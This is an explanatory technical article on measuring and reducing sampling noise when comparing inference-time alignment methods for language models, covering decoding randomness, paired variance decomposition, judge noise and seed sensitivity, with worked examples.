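# Controlling sampling variance when comparing inference-time alignment methods

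## Inference-time alignment methods and the randomness in their scores

Inference-time alignment methods change what a language model writes without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A simple method draws several answers to the same question and returns the one scored highest by a second model, which is trained to predict human preferences. Such methods suit people who cannot retrain a model. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car manufacturer that wants to adapt another company's in-car assistant to its own customers, and can draw answers from the model but cannot change its weights (*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*).

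Most of these methods rely on random draws, so the same method can score differently each time it runs on the same test. Suppose two methods each answer the same 500 prompts once, and one gets 355 right (71%) while the other gets 345 (69%). The ten-prompt gap may come from a better method or from chance, and telling which requires some knowledge of where the randomness comes from.

### How a language model draws its text

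A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the raw score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the user sets. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI agents, uses a toy customer-service model with four possible next tokens, whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. With these scores fixed, the probabilities change with temperature as follows.

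| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask to clarify | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

As T approaches zero, the procedure approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and uses no random numbers. At higher temperatures, the program lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and draws a random number in that range. At T = 1, the first token covers 0 to 0.637 and the second covers 0.637 to 0.839, so a draw of 0.70 picks "escalate case". The program then appends the token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text. One different token early on can therefore change the rest of the answer.

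The random numbers come from an algorithm, and a starting number called the seed determines their entire sequence. Reusing the seed reproduces the same answer if the model, prompt, settings and arithmetic also stay the same.

Many systems also truncate the distribution by dropping unlikely tokens before the draw and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p sampling, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the largest one. In the toy model at T = 1, top-p with p = 0.8 keeps two tokens, since 0.637 + 0.202 = 0.839. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 has a cut-off of 0.064 and keeps three tokens.

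Top-p and min-p differ most when a confident model runs at a high temperature. Nguyen and colleagues use an unfinished sentence about what a rainbow refracts, to which the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% at T = 1 but only 34.4% at T = 3. At T = 3, top-p raises "light" to just 38% and still allows "water" and "moisture". Min-p raises it to 81%, gives "sunlight" the other 19%, and excludes all other tokens.

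The order in which a program applies temperature and truncation also matters, because temperature changes the probabilities that top-p and min-p depend on (La Rosa, 2026, *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*). In the toy model at T = 2, top-p with p = 0.8 keeps three tokens if the program applies temperature first and two if it truncates first. Two research groups could therefore report identical settings but have run different methods.

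Temperature and truncation settings also affect a model's average score, as well as its variability. Default temperatures typically lie between 0.6 and 1.0. La Rosa ran thirteen models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 on 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across 14 subject categories. From 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points, mostly because their output reached the length limit or never stated an answer, while the other seven lost at most 10. Temperature and truncation are therefore part of a method's definition, and if they differ by accident, the comparison is not between the methods it names.

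### Selecting a finished answer and steering each token

Best-of-N draws N candidate answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score from a reward model or another scorer. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) describes the general pattern as sampling, evaluating and selecting.

Majority voting extracts the final answer from each candidate and returns the most frequent one, so it needs no scorer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced it under the name self-consistency and reported results averaged over ten runs of 40 samples each. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains the idea: several lines of reasoning can lead to the same correct answer, whereas mistakes tend to lead to different answers.

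Suppose a model attempts an arithmetic problem five times and gets 12, 15, 12, 12 and 15, and a reward model scores these attempts 0.4, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. Majority voting returns 12 and best-of-5 returns 15. Once the five attempts exist, both results are determined, provided the rule for ties is fixed. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026), for example, gives a tied vote to the answer that occurred first in its experiments. Some other selection rules add randomness. Soft best-of-N, which Hsu and colleagues discuss, picks a candidate with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the candidate's score and λ sets how strongly the choice favours high scores.

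Reward-guided decoding intervenes earlier, at every token. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, write the rule for this family of methods as

score(v) = log p(v) + w · r(text so far, followed by v)

where p(v) is the model's probability for token v, r is the reward and w is a weight. In the toy model at T = 1, a weighted reward advantage of 1.15 for "escalate case" would make it exactly as likely as "look up order". Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, an early method of this kind, take the k most probable tokens at each step (ten in their main experiments), score the text that each would produce, and either keep the best token or draw one at random according to the scores. The version that keeps the best token uses no random draws at all.

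Unlike other methods, those in this family must score partial answers during decoding, even though reward models are usually trained on complete ones. Khanov and colleagues apply an ordinary reward model to the partial answer anyway. CD-Q, a rival method, trains a separate function to predict the complete answer's reward, and Chittepu and colleagues credit that difference for its better results in their tests.

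Best-of-N and majority voting are selection rules, which pick from finished answers. Temperature changes, truncation and reward guidance are decoding methods, which alter the distribution the answers are sampled from. An experimenter therefore has to control for luck differently in each case. Two selection rules can be compared on the same stored candidates, so neither benefits from a luckier draw. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) does this with 81,390 sets of eight candidates. Two decoding methods ordinarily can't share finished answers, because each must produce its own, but they can share the random numbers that pick the tokens.

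The measure used to evaluate answers should also be separate from the score a method uses to produce or select them. Schweisthal and colleagues tested best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 prompts. The winning answer's reward score kept rising with N, while accuracy could peak and then fall. Khanov and colleagues report a 19.56% gain in average reward, but they measured it with the same reward model that had steered the decoding. The gain confirms that the steering works but is weak evidence that the answers are better. Their separate comparison of answers to 300 prompts, judged by GPT-4, is more useful evidence of answer quality.

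### The quantity that a comparison seeks

Write A(x, ε) for the score of method A on prompt x when the random draws come out as ε. The method's expected score averages this over all prompts of the kind that the test represents and over all possible draws. With B as the second method, a comparison seeks the difference between the two expected scores:

Δ = E[A(x, ε)] − E[B(x, ε′)]

An experiment on n prompts, each run once, yields something else:

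D = (1/n) Σᵢ [A(xᵢ, εᵢ) − B(xᵢ, ε′ᵢ)]

When the scores are 71% and 69%, the observed difference D is two points. Another run on the same prompts would probably give a different D, and so would another 500 prompts, but the true difference Δ would not change. Δ could be two points, five points, or zero. It could also be negative, which would mean that the method with the lower score is better. People choosing a method want to know Δ, but the tables in papers report D.

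The definition of Δ doesn't specify whether the prompts are a fixed list or a sample from a wider population. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, observes that for some tests only the particular questions matter, as with a driving theory test whose questions are public. The average is then over that fixed list, and the choice of prompts adds no randomness. Most benchmarks, however, stand in for a wider population of questions.

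When answers can't be checked as right or wrong, researchers often replace the score with a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one method's answer to another's. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, count a tie as half a win, so 50% means no difference. They favour the win rate because human preference data usually consists of comparisons between pairs of answers, which makes the numerical value of a reward somewhat artificial. Like Δ, the win rate is an expectation over prompts and draws, so an estimate from a single experiment has the same kind of random error.

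### Where chance enters

Prompt noise is the variation in a score that comes from which questions happen to be drawn for the test. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Even if both models always answer a given question the same way, this result gives little reason to prefer the second. If each question drawn has a 50% chance of being one that a model can answer, the number correct typically differs from its average by about five. Rerunning the models on the same 100 questions, however many times, will not reveal this noise.

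Token sampling can change a model's score on a fixed prompt from run to run, which is called generation noise. For example, a model may be right in seven attempts out of ten, but a single run records only one attempt. Best-of-N and majority voting usually reduce this noise but don't eliminate it, since a new set of candidates can still produce a different winner.

When a language model grades the answers, it adds variation to the scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models judge each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict. That figure is probably high for everyday use, because the answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality. It may also partly reflect the order of the answers, which varied at random between trials. Other judges are no more consistent on hard material.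 In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable of three judges gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases from MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions.

Setting the judge's temperature to zero makes its verdicts more consistent, but not necessarily less biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts but clearly favoured answers based on their position in the prompt. Showing each pair in both orders helps with this bias, while averaging over repeats does not.

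Hardware can affect a model's output because computers round the results of arithmetic. Rounding means that (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of additions depends on the type and number of processors and on how many prompts the system handles at once. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested twelve such configurations using greedy decoding, which ought to give identical text every time. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" was ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point, and the two answers diverged from there. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of about 9 percentage points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, and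 about 1 point on the larger MATH500. Calculating in 32-bit precision removed nearly all of this variation.

Rounding also affects outputs under random sampling. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), it shifts token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 the most and barely changes those near 0 or 1. Fixing the seed therefore doesn't guarantee the same output, because the same random number can select a different token once the probabilities have shifted.

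### Variance, covariance and standard error

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. For a score that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the variance is p(1 − p). The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates. For an average over n independently chosen prompts, it equals √(variance / n). A method that scores 71% on 500 prompts has a standard error of √(0.71 × 0.29 / 500), or about 2.0 percentage points, and one that scores 69% has a standard error of about 2.1 points.

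A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 experiments. The intervals for the two methods are roughly 67% to 75% and 65% to 73%, and they account for randomness in both the choice of prompts and the token sampling.

The intervals overlap heavily, but that isn't enough to call the result a tie, because each interval describes one method alone and both methods answered the same 500 prompts. If those prompts happened to be easy, both scores rose together. Covariance measures this tendency as the average product of the two scores' deviations from their own means. It is positive when the methods tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts, and zero when their successes are unrelated.

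Interpreting a score of 71% against one of 69% requires knowing their covariance and how much each would change on a second run. The percentages alone don't provide either. For example, a method that always passes the same 355 prompts and a method that passes every prompt with probability 0.71 can both score 71%, but only the second method's score would vary between runs.

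## The variance of a difference between two methods

Suppose methods A and B score 71% and 69% on the same 500 prompts. The standard error of the two-point gap depends on how many prompts the methods had different results on, which the scores alone don't determine. If they differed on 12 prompts, with A alone succeeding on 11 and B alone on one, the standard error is 0.7 points. If they differed on 200 prompts, with A alone succeeding on 105 and B alone on 95, it is 2.8 points.

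Both figures follow from a formula that Wang gives for pass-or-fail tests:

Var(A − B) = q(A) + q(B) − (q(A) − q(B))²

Here q(A) is the share of prompts on which only A succeeds, and q(B) is the share on which only B does. The standard error is √(variance / n), as for a single score. The formula combines prompt noise and generation noise, which need different remedies.

### Splitting the variance of one method

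Let a(x) be method A's expected score on prompt x, averaged over all random draws, and let μ be the average of a(x) over all prompts. The distance of any single score from μ has two parts:

A(x, ε) − μ = [a(x) − μ] + [A(x, ε) − a(x)]

The bracket [a(x) − μ] depends only on how hard the prompt is for A, while [A(x, ε) − a(x)] is luck. To get the variance, square both sides and average. The cross product disappears, because luck averages to zero on every prompt, easy or hard. The result is the law of total variance:

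Var(A) = Var[a(x)] + E[Var(A | x)]

In words, total variance equals prompt variance plus generation variance, where Var(A | x) is the variance of A's score on one fixed prompt.

If easy and hard prompts are equally common on a test, and a method succeeds with probability 0.9 on the easy ones and 0.3 on the hard ones, its average score is 0.6. The total variance is therefore 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each success rate is 0.3 from the average, so the prompt variance is 0.3² = 0.09. The generation variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on the easy prompts and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on the hard ones, which averages 0.15. The prompt and generation variances add up to the total of 0.24.

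If the method answers n prompts K times each, the variance of its average score is

(prompt variance + generation variance / K) / n

Adding prompts reduces both the prompt variance and the generation variance, while sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the generation variance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a test where the success rates on individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The prompt variance is then 1/12 and the generation variance 1/6. Sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the total variance by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, however many answers are sampled.

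Dividing by n assumes that the prompts are independent. Some tests ask several questions about the same passage, and a method that misreads the passage may fail them all. On DROP, a reading test of this kind, Miller found that accounting for which questions share a passage tripled the standard error.

### The central equation

The same steps work for a difference. Let b(x) be method B's expected score on prompt x, and let Δ again be the true difference between the methods. Then

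A − B − Δ = [a(x) − b(x) − Δ] + [A − a(x)] − [B − b(x)]

Squaring and averaging gives the equation on which the rest of the analysis depends:

Var(A − B) = P + G(A) + G(B) − 2C

- P is the variance of a(x) − b(x) across prompts, or how unevenly A's advantage is spread over them.
- G(A) and G(B) are the generation variances of the two methods.
- C is their generation covariance: the covariance of the two scores on a fixed prompt, averaged over prompts. It is positive when the methods tend to be lucky together.

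For an experiment with n prompts and K repeats, the observed difference D has variance

Var(D) = [P + (G(A) + G(B) − 2C) / K] / n

When the methods use separate random draws, their scores on a given prompt vary independently, so the covariance C is zero. Miller's formula for planning experiments uses the equation without the covariance term. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, prove that sharing random numbers between the methods lowers the variance of the difference by twice the covariance. If C is negative, sharing increases the variance.

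Pairing by prompt affects P, which expands to Var[a(x)] + Var[b(x)] − 2Cov[a(x), b(x)]. If the same prompts are hard for both methods, most of the variation in difficulty cancels. The covariance is zero when each method answers its own set of prompts, so nothing cancels.

Suppose method B succeeds with probability 0.8 on the easy prompts above and 0.3 on the hard ones, so A's true success rate is five points higher on average. The table shows how each remedy changes the variance and the resulting standard error for a test of 500 prompts.

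| Design | What changes | Variance per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each method | – | 0.4875 | 3.1 points |
| Same prompts | P falls from 0.1525 to 0.0025 | 0.3375 | 2.6 points |
| Same prompts, ten repeats | generation part falls from 0.335 to 0.0335 | 0.0360 | 0.8 points |
| Same prompts, shared draws | C rises from 0 to 0.145 | 0.0475 | 1.0 points |

Ten repeats require ten times as many answers. Sharing draws requires no extra answers, but 0.145 is the largest covariance possible at these success rates, and real methods will usually have a smaller one.

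Pairing rarely requires extra runs, since researchers nearly always run both methods on the same prompts. They lose its benefit if they combine the two methods' separate standard errors, because that calculation ignores the covariance and overstates the uncertainty in the difference. Taking the standard error of the per-prompt differences accounts for the covariance.

### How large the parts are in practice

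Wang made the broadest measurements of these quantities. A paired standard error describes a pair of models, so a leaderboard can't simply list one beside each model. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline doesn't solve this, because two models may both differ greatly from the baseline but hardly at all from each other. Wang therefore applied the paired analysis to every pair of models on many tests, using millions of scored answers. The plots omit pairs more than five standard errors apart, whose ranking is clear.

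HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, illustrates what is at stake. For typical pairs of models that solve about half the problems, Wang gives these figures:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over repeats | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
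| Paired, averaged over repeats | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Averaging reduces the noise from randomness in the answers, and pairing reduces the noise from differences in prompt difficulty. Using either alone leaves a large source of noise, but using both can lower the smallest gap a test can detect from 12 points to between two and four.

On MATH500, Wang had about 1,000 answers to each question from each model, enough to measure each part of the variance precisely. The standard error from generation was typically about twice the one from prompts, so generation noise made up roughly four fifths of the variance of a difference. For two training runs that started from the same model, the generation error was about six times the prompt error on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. Averaging each task's score over five successive versions of the models raised the measured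 gap from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

Two inference-time methods applied to one model should also score poorly on mostly the same prompts, which would keep P small. A method that raises scores on some prompts and lowers them on others would increase P, even if its average score barely changed.

The parts of this variance vary, but their total is fairly predictable. Wang found that, with one answer per question, the variance of a paired difference is close to the variance of one model's score, p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of either model. For the methods that score 71% and 69% on 500 prompts, this gives a standard error of about 2.0 points, compared with 2.9 from an unpaired calculation. The gap between the methods is therefore about one standard error, and two equally good methods would show a gap at least that large in roughly a third of experiments.

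If the noise split in the same proportions as on MATH500, enough repeats would reduce that standard error to about 0.9 points. A gap that stayed at two points would then be hard to attribute to chance.

Wang explains the rule with a model of question difficulty. Most questions are either easy or hard for a given model, so success rates u cluster near 0 and 1. A Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution has this shape and fits the data well. Its mean is p and the average of u² is p(1 + p)/2, so the average of u(1 − u) is p(1 − p)/2. If two models have the same success rate on every question and answer independently, P is zero and each model contributes p(1 − p)/2 of generation variance, for a total of p(1 − p).

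The derivation assumes fresh, independent answers from both models, so the rule should fail without them. On SWE-bench Verified, two SWE-Fixer results fell off the predicted curve because they differed by a deterministic filter rather than a new set of answers. Selection rules that share candidates also lack independent answers, so the rule could greatly overstate their noise. Wang also found that the rule breaks down on multiple-choice tests when models score close to random guessing.

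### Estimating the parts from a few repeats

Estimates of P need a correction when the number of repeats is small. Suppose an experimenter unknowingly compares method A with an identical copy of itself, using five repeats per prompt. The true P is zero. But the average of five answers still contains luck, so the copies will seem to differ more on some prompts than on others. With generation variances of 0.15 each, this adds (0.15 + 0.15)/5 = 0.06 to the apparent P. With separate random draws, the corrected estimate is

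P ≈ variance of the average differences across prompts − (G(A) + G(B)) / K

where the estimates of G(A) and G(B) divide by K − 1 and not by K. More prompts will not cure the error, since every prompt has the same bias. When Wang drew five answers per question from the MATH500 data, uncorrected estimates of the prompt variance were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

The correction is only for estimating how much of the noise comes from prompts. The standard error of D should use the uncorrected variance, because the random variation that remains after five repeats also affects D.

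Wang's central equation holds for any numerical score, including the unsafe rate in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026), which is calculated by averaging judged responses on each prompt and then across prompts. But the p(1 − p) rule and the dominance of generation noise are empirical findings, and all of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so these findings may not carry over to measures of safety or helpfulness. Wang also warns that the usual normal approximation is less reliable with fewer than a few hundred questions.

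### How temperature and selection change the balance

Lowering the temperature makes answers more repeatable but does not necessarily reduce the total noise in a difference between two methods. Wang tested this on CRUXEval, which asks models to reason about short programs. Most of the noise came from generation at a temperature of 0.8 and from prompts at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

Miller's example of evenly spread success rates shows how this can happen. Suppose the questions are true-or-false. At temperature 1, the prompt variance is 1/12 and the generation variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it gets half the questions right every time and the other half wrong every time. The generation variance is now zero, but the prompt variance has tripled to 1/4. Repeats could have removed the generation variance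 at temperature 1, but they can't reduce the prompt variance that replaced it. Pairing still helps when the same questions are hard for both methods.

Selection can shift the balance in the same way or reduce the total, depending on how it picks the answer. Best-of-N with a perfect checker succeeds whenever at least one candidate is correct. On a prompt with single-sample success rate s, this has probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, which Bay and Yearick (2026) call coverage in *When More Sampling Hurts*. With s = 0.3 and eight candidates, coverage is 1 − 0.7⁸ = 0.942, and the generation variance on that prompt falls from 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to 0.942 × 0.058 = 0.054.

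Under majority voting, more candidates can make the wrong answer more likely to win on a hard prompt. The table applies both rules to the two kinds of prompt from the first example, assuming for the vote that all wrong answers agree.

| Method | Success on easy and hard prompts | Prompt variance | Generation variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.900 and 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.150 | 0.240 |
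| Majority vote of five | 0.991 and 0.163 | 0.172 | 0.072 | 0.244 |
| Best-of-8, perfect checker | 1.000 and 0.942 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.028 |

The vote halves the generation variance but nearly doubles the prompt variance, so the total hardly changes. The perfect checker removes most of both, and nearly all the remaining variance comes from generation.

A learned reward model will generally perform somewhere between a majority vote and a perfect checker, and the gap between those two can be wide. In data that Bay and Yearick analysed, a small Llama model answered each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. At least one answer was correct for 88% of the problems, but majority voting got only 45% right and improved little beyond 64 answers. The noise in best-of-N therefore depends on the scorer, and measurements on single answers are not enough to estimate it.

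A repeat is one full run of a method, including all its candidates. One repeat of best-of-8, for example, generates eight new candidates and selects one answer. Averaging the scores from several repeats gives a better estimate of the method's expected score, but voting over their selected answers creates a new method with a different expected score.

Wang gives two examples in which the gap between models on single answers differs from the gap once an inference-time method is applied. In the first, one model is right 60% of the time on every question and another 90%. Majority voting over enough answers takes both to 100%, so the 30-point gap vanishes. In the second, model A is right 10% of the time on every question, while model B is always right on half the questions and never on the rest. B has the higher average, but with a perfect checker and enough candidates, A reaches 100% and B stays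 at 50%. Experimenters should therefore measure the gap and its noise on the complete method they intend to use.

### Why a new prompt is worth more than a repeat

Two answers to the same prompt share its difficulty, so together they reveal less about a method's average score than answers to two different prompts. The intraclass correlation ρ measures the overlap. It is the share of a score's total variance that comes from prompts:

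ρ = prompt variance / (prompt variance + generation variance)

Substituting ρ into the variance of an average shows that K answers to one prompt are worth

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

answers to separate prompts. However large K becomes, this effective sample size never exceeds 1/ρ. For the prompts with success rates of 0.9 and 0.3, ρ is 0.09/0.24 = 0.375. Eight answers to a prompt are worth 2.2 answers to new ones, and an unlimited number are worth 2.7.

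Bay and Yearick estimated ρ from stored data in which two Llama 3 models answered each problem from GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset up to 10,000 times. The estimates ranged from 0.41 to 0.61, close to the one-half that Wang's Beta distribution implies. At these values, 10,000 answers to one problem are only about as informative about a model's accuracy on the test as one answer to each of two problems.

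At a lower temperature, repeats helped even less. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 recent programming problems five times each at a temperature of 0.3. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, and for the median model even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14%.

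Treating repeats as separate prompts can therefore create false confidence. When Zhou and colleagues pooled each model's 495 runs as though they were independent, the intervals were only about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems. For measuring performance on just those 99 problems, the same intervals were about twice as wide as they should be, since the choice of problems then adds no noise.

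When the number of answers is fixed and prompts are free, taking one answer per prompt is the most precise design. *How Low Can You Go* (2026), a paper on a fine-tuning method, uses this design to score candidate models. But good test problems are often expensive. In the setting that Zhou and colleagues studied, taking repeated answers to the same problem became worthwhile once a new problem cost more than about 3.5 model runs.

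These results seem to conflict with Wang's finding that repeats can make a comparison several times more sensitive. The explanation is that Bay and Yearick, like Zhou and colleagues, estimated ρ for the score of one model. In a paired difference, most of the shared difficulty has already cancelled, so prompts account for less of the remaining variance. The corresponding correlation is

ρ(A − B) = P / (P + G(A) + G(B) − 2C)

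On MATH500, where Wang found a generation error about twice the prompt error, prompts account for roughly 0.2 of the variance, so repeats of one prompt can be worth up to five new prompts. For the two related training runs on SWE-bench Verified, the share is about 0.03, which raises the limit to 37. Repeats are therefore a poor way to measure one method's accuracy but a good way to compare two similar methods on a fixed set of prompts.

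### Noise from the judge

The noise of a language-model judge adds one more term to the equation. Let J(A) and J(B) be the variance of the judge's score for a fixed answer from each method, and let R be the number of times it independently scores each answer. The variance of the observed difference becomes

Var(D) = [P + (G(A) + G(B) − 2C) / K + (J(A) + J(B)) / (K × R)] / n

If the judge compares the two answers directly, each verdict adds one variance in place of J(A) + J(B).

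More judge calls on the same answers reduce only the judge's part of the variance, while more answers or prompts reduce that part and others too. Yagubyan found that a pair of answers needed 11 verdicts on average for the majority verdict to match the majority of 50 with 95% probability. Settling one close pair may take that many calls, but a comparison across hundreds of prompts doesn't need every verdict settled, because independent errors average out. If judge calls make up most of the cost, spreading them over new prompts will usually reduce the variance more than repeating them on the same answers.

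In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) measured the parts of the variance on MT-Bench's 80 questions. Five models each answered every question ten times, and the same five models scored every answer from 1 to 10. The balance differed from that on Wang's correctness tests. For each model's score, the generation variance was at most 0.27, and for two models it was too small to detect. The variance across questions ranged from 0.39 to 1.53, and the residual variance in judges' scores from 0.56 to 1.49. The residual isn't purely random, because it includes each judge's biases on particular questions, which asking the same judge again would not average out.

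Judges also differ in how generous they are overall. Adding prompts, answers or calls to the same judge does not reduce this bias. If one of the five judges, chosen at random, does all the scoring, differences in generosity account for more than 94% of the variance in each model's MT-Bench score. Similarly, in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores for the same output had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.22 across three judges, depending on the measure, but only 0.04 to 0.05 when one judge scored it repeatedly.

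A judge's offset cancels from a paired difference if the judge is equally generous to both methods, but Zhu and colleagues' results show that this isn't guaranteed. With GPT-5.2 as judge, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 8.20 and Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 6.09. With Qwen as judge, both models averaged 8.02, so the gap was about two points under one judge and zero under the other. Two inference-time methods that use the same model will probably produce more similar answers, so more of the offset should cancel, but it may not if one method produces longer answers and the judge favours length.

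Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating the judges so that each scores an equal share of the answers, which needs no more calls than a single judge. They tested this by repeatedly drawing samples with five judge calls per question. With a single judge, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of samples, compared with 20% under rotation. Rotation cancels the average differences between judges, but any bias the whole panel shares remains.

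## How much scores change with the random seed

Seed sensitivity is how much a method's score changes when only the seed changes. On a fixed set of n prompts, it is the generation noise from the central equation. The score from one run typically differs from the method's expected score on those prompts by √(G/n), where G is the generation variance. With G = 0.15, that is 1.7 points on 500 prompts and 7.1 points on 30.

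Fixing the random seed lets researchers reproduce a run exactly, but it does not measure or reduce the variation between runs. If a method with an expected score of 69% happens to score 71% with seed 42, running it again with seed 42 gives 71% again. Researchers can measure the variation by running several seeds, and reduce it by averaging the scores over those seeds or using more prompts. Reporting only the best seed makes a method look better than it is, and running two methods with the same seed does not guarantee that their random errors cancel.

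### Training seeds and sampling seeds

A sampling seed determines which tokens a trained model draws. A training seed determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples, so changing it produces a different model. Inference-time methods don't change the model's weights, so their users mostly deal with sampling seeds. Training seeds also matter when a method has a learned component, such as the reward model in best-of-N. Retraining that reward model with a new training seed would change its scores somewhat, and using more sampling seeds would not reveal that variation.

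Much of the earlier work on seeds concerned training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues tested reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions. They trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average results differed enough to look as if they came from two different algorithms. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues found that some conclusions about systems trained on Atari games changed once the analysis accounted for the small number of runs. The same year, Bouthillier and colleagues showed that the choice of data, training settings and starting weights markedly affects machine-learning benchmark results.

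*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) measured how scores vary between language models trained from different starting weights. This variation is separate from the variation caused by randomly sampling one model's tokens.

### Nine models and twenty sampling seeds

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested six reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion, using 20 sampling seeds for each model at a temperature of 0.8. Scores on AIME'24 (30 problems) and AMC'23 (40 problems) varied by 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds. One problem is worth 3.3 points on AIME'24, so a ten-point change there is a difference of three correct answers.

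The paper calls these swings standard deviations, but the standard deviations in its results table are mostly between 3 and 9 points for AIME'24. The larger figures look more like the difference between the best and worst runs, because twenty runs with a standard deviation of 4 points typically span about 15 points.

A test this small should produce swings of this size. DeepSeek's R1-Distill model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 28.7% on the 30 problems of AIME'24. Under Wang's model of question difficulty, its generation variance is 0.287 × 0.713 / 2 = 0.102, which implies a standard deviation of √(0.102/30), or 5.8 points. The measured standard deviation was 4.8 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was only 0.3 points, although that estimate comes from three seeds.

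Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on small tests. Ten is a convenient number, and averaging more runs continues to reduce the standard deviation. For R1-Distill, it falls from 4.8 points for a single run to 1.5 for an average of ten and 1.1 for an average of twenty.

They then retested models that other groups had trained from R1-Distill with reinforcement learning. The table gives ten-seed averages for seven of them. The column of standard errors gives each gain on AIME'24 divided by √((s² + 4.8²)/10), where s is the new model's standard deviation.

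| Model | AIME'24 score and standard deviation | Gain over R1-Distill | Gain in standard errors | Gain on AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 7.6 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
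| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 8.3 | 3.2 | 8.0 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but the retest found no significant improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues also note that the gains from recent methods fall within the variation in R1-Distill's own scores across seeds. They conclude that most of these methods bring no meaningful improvement and that only DeepScaleR's gains are robust across tests.

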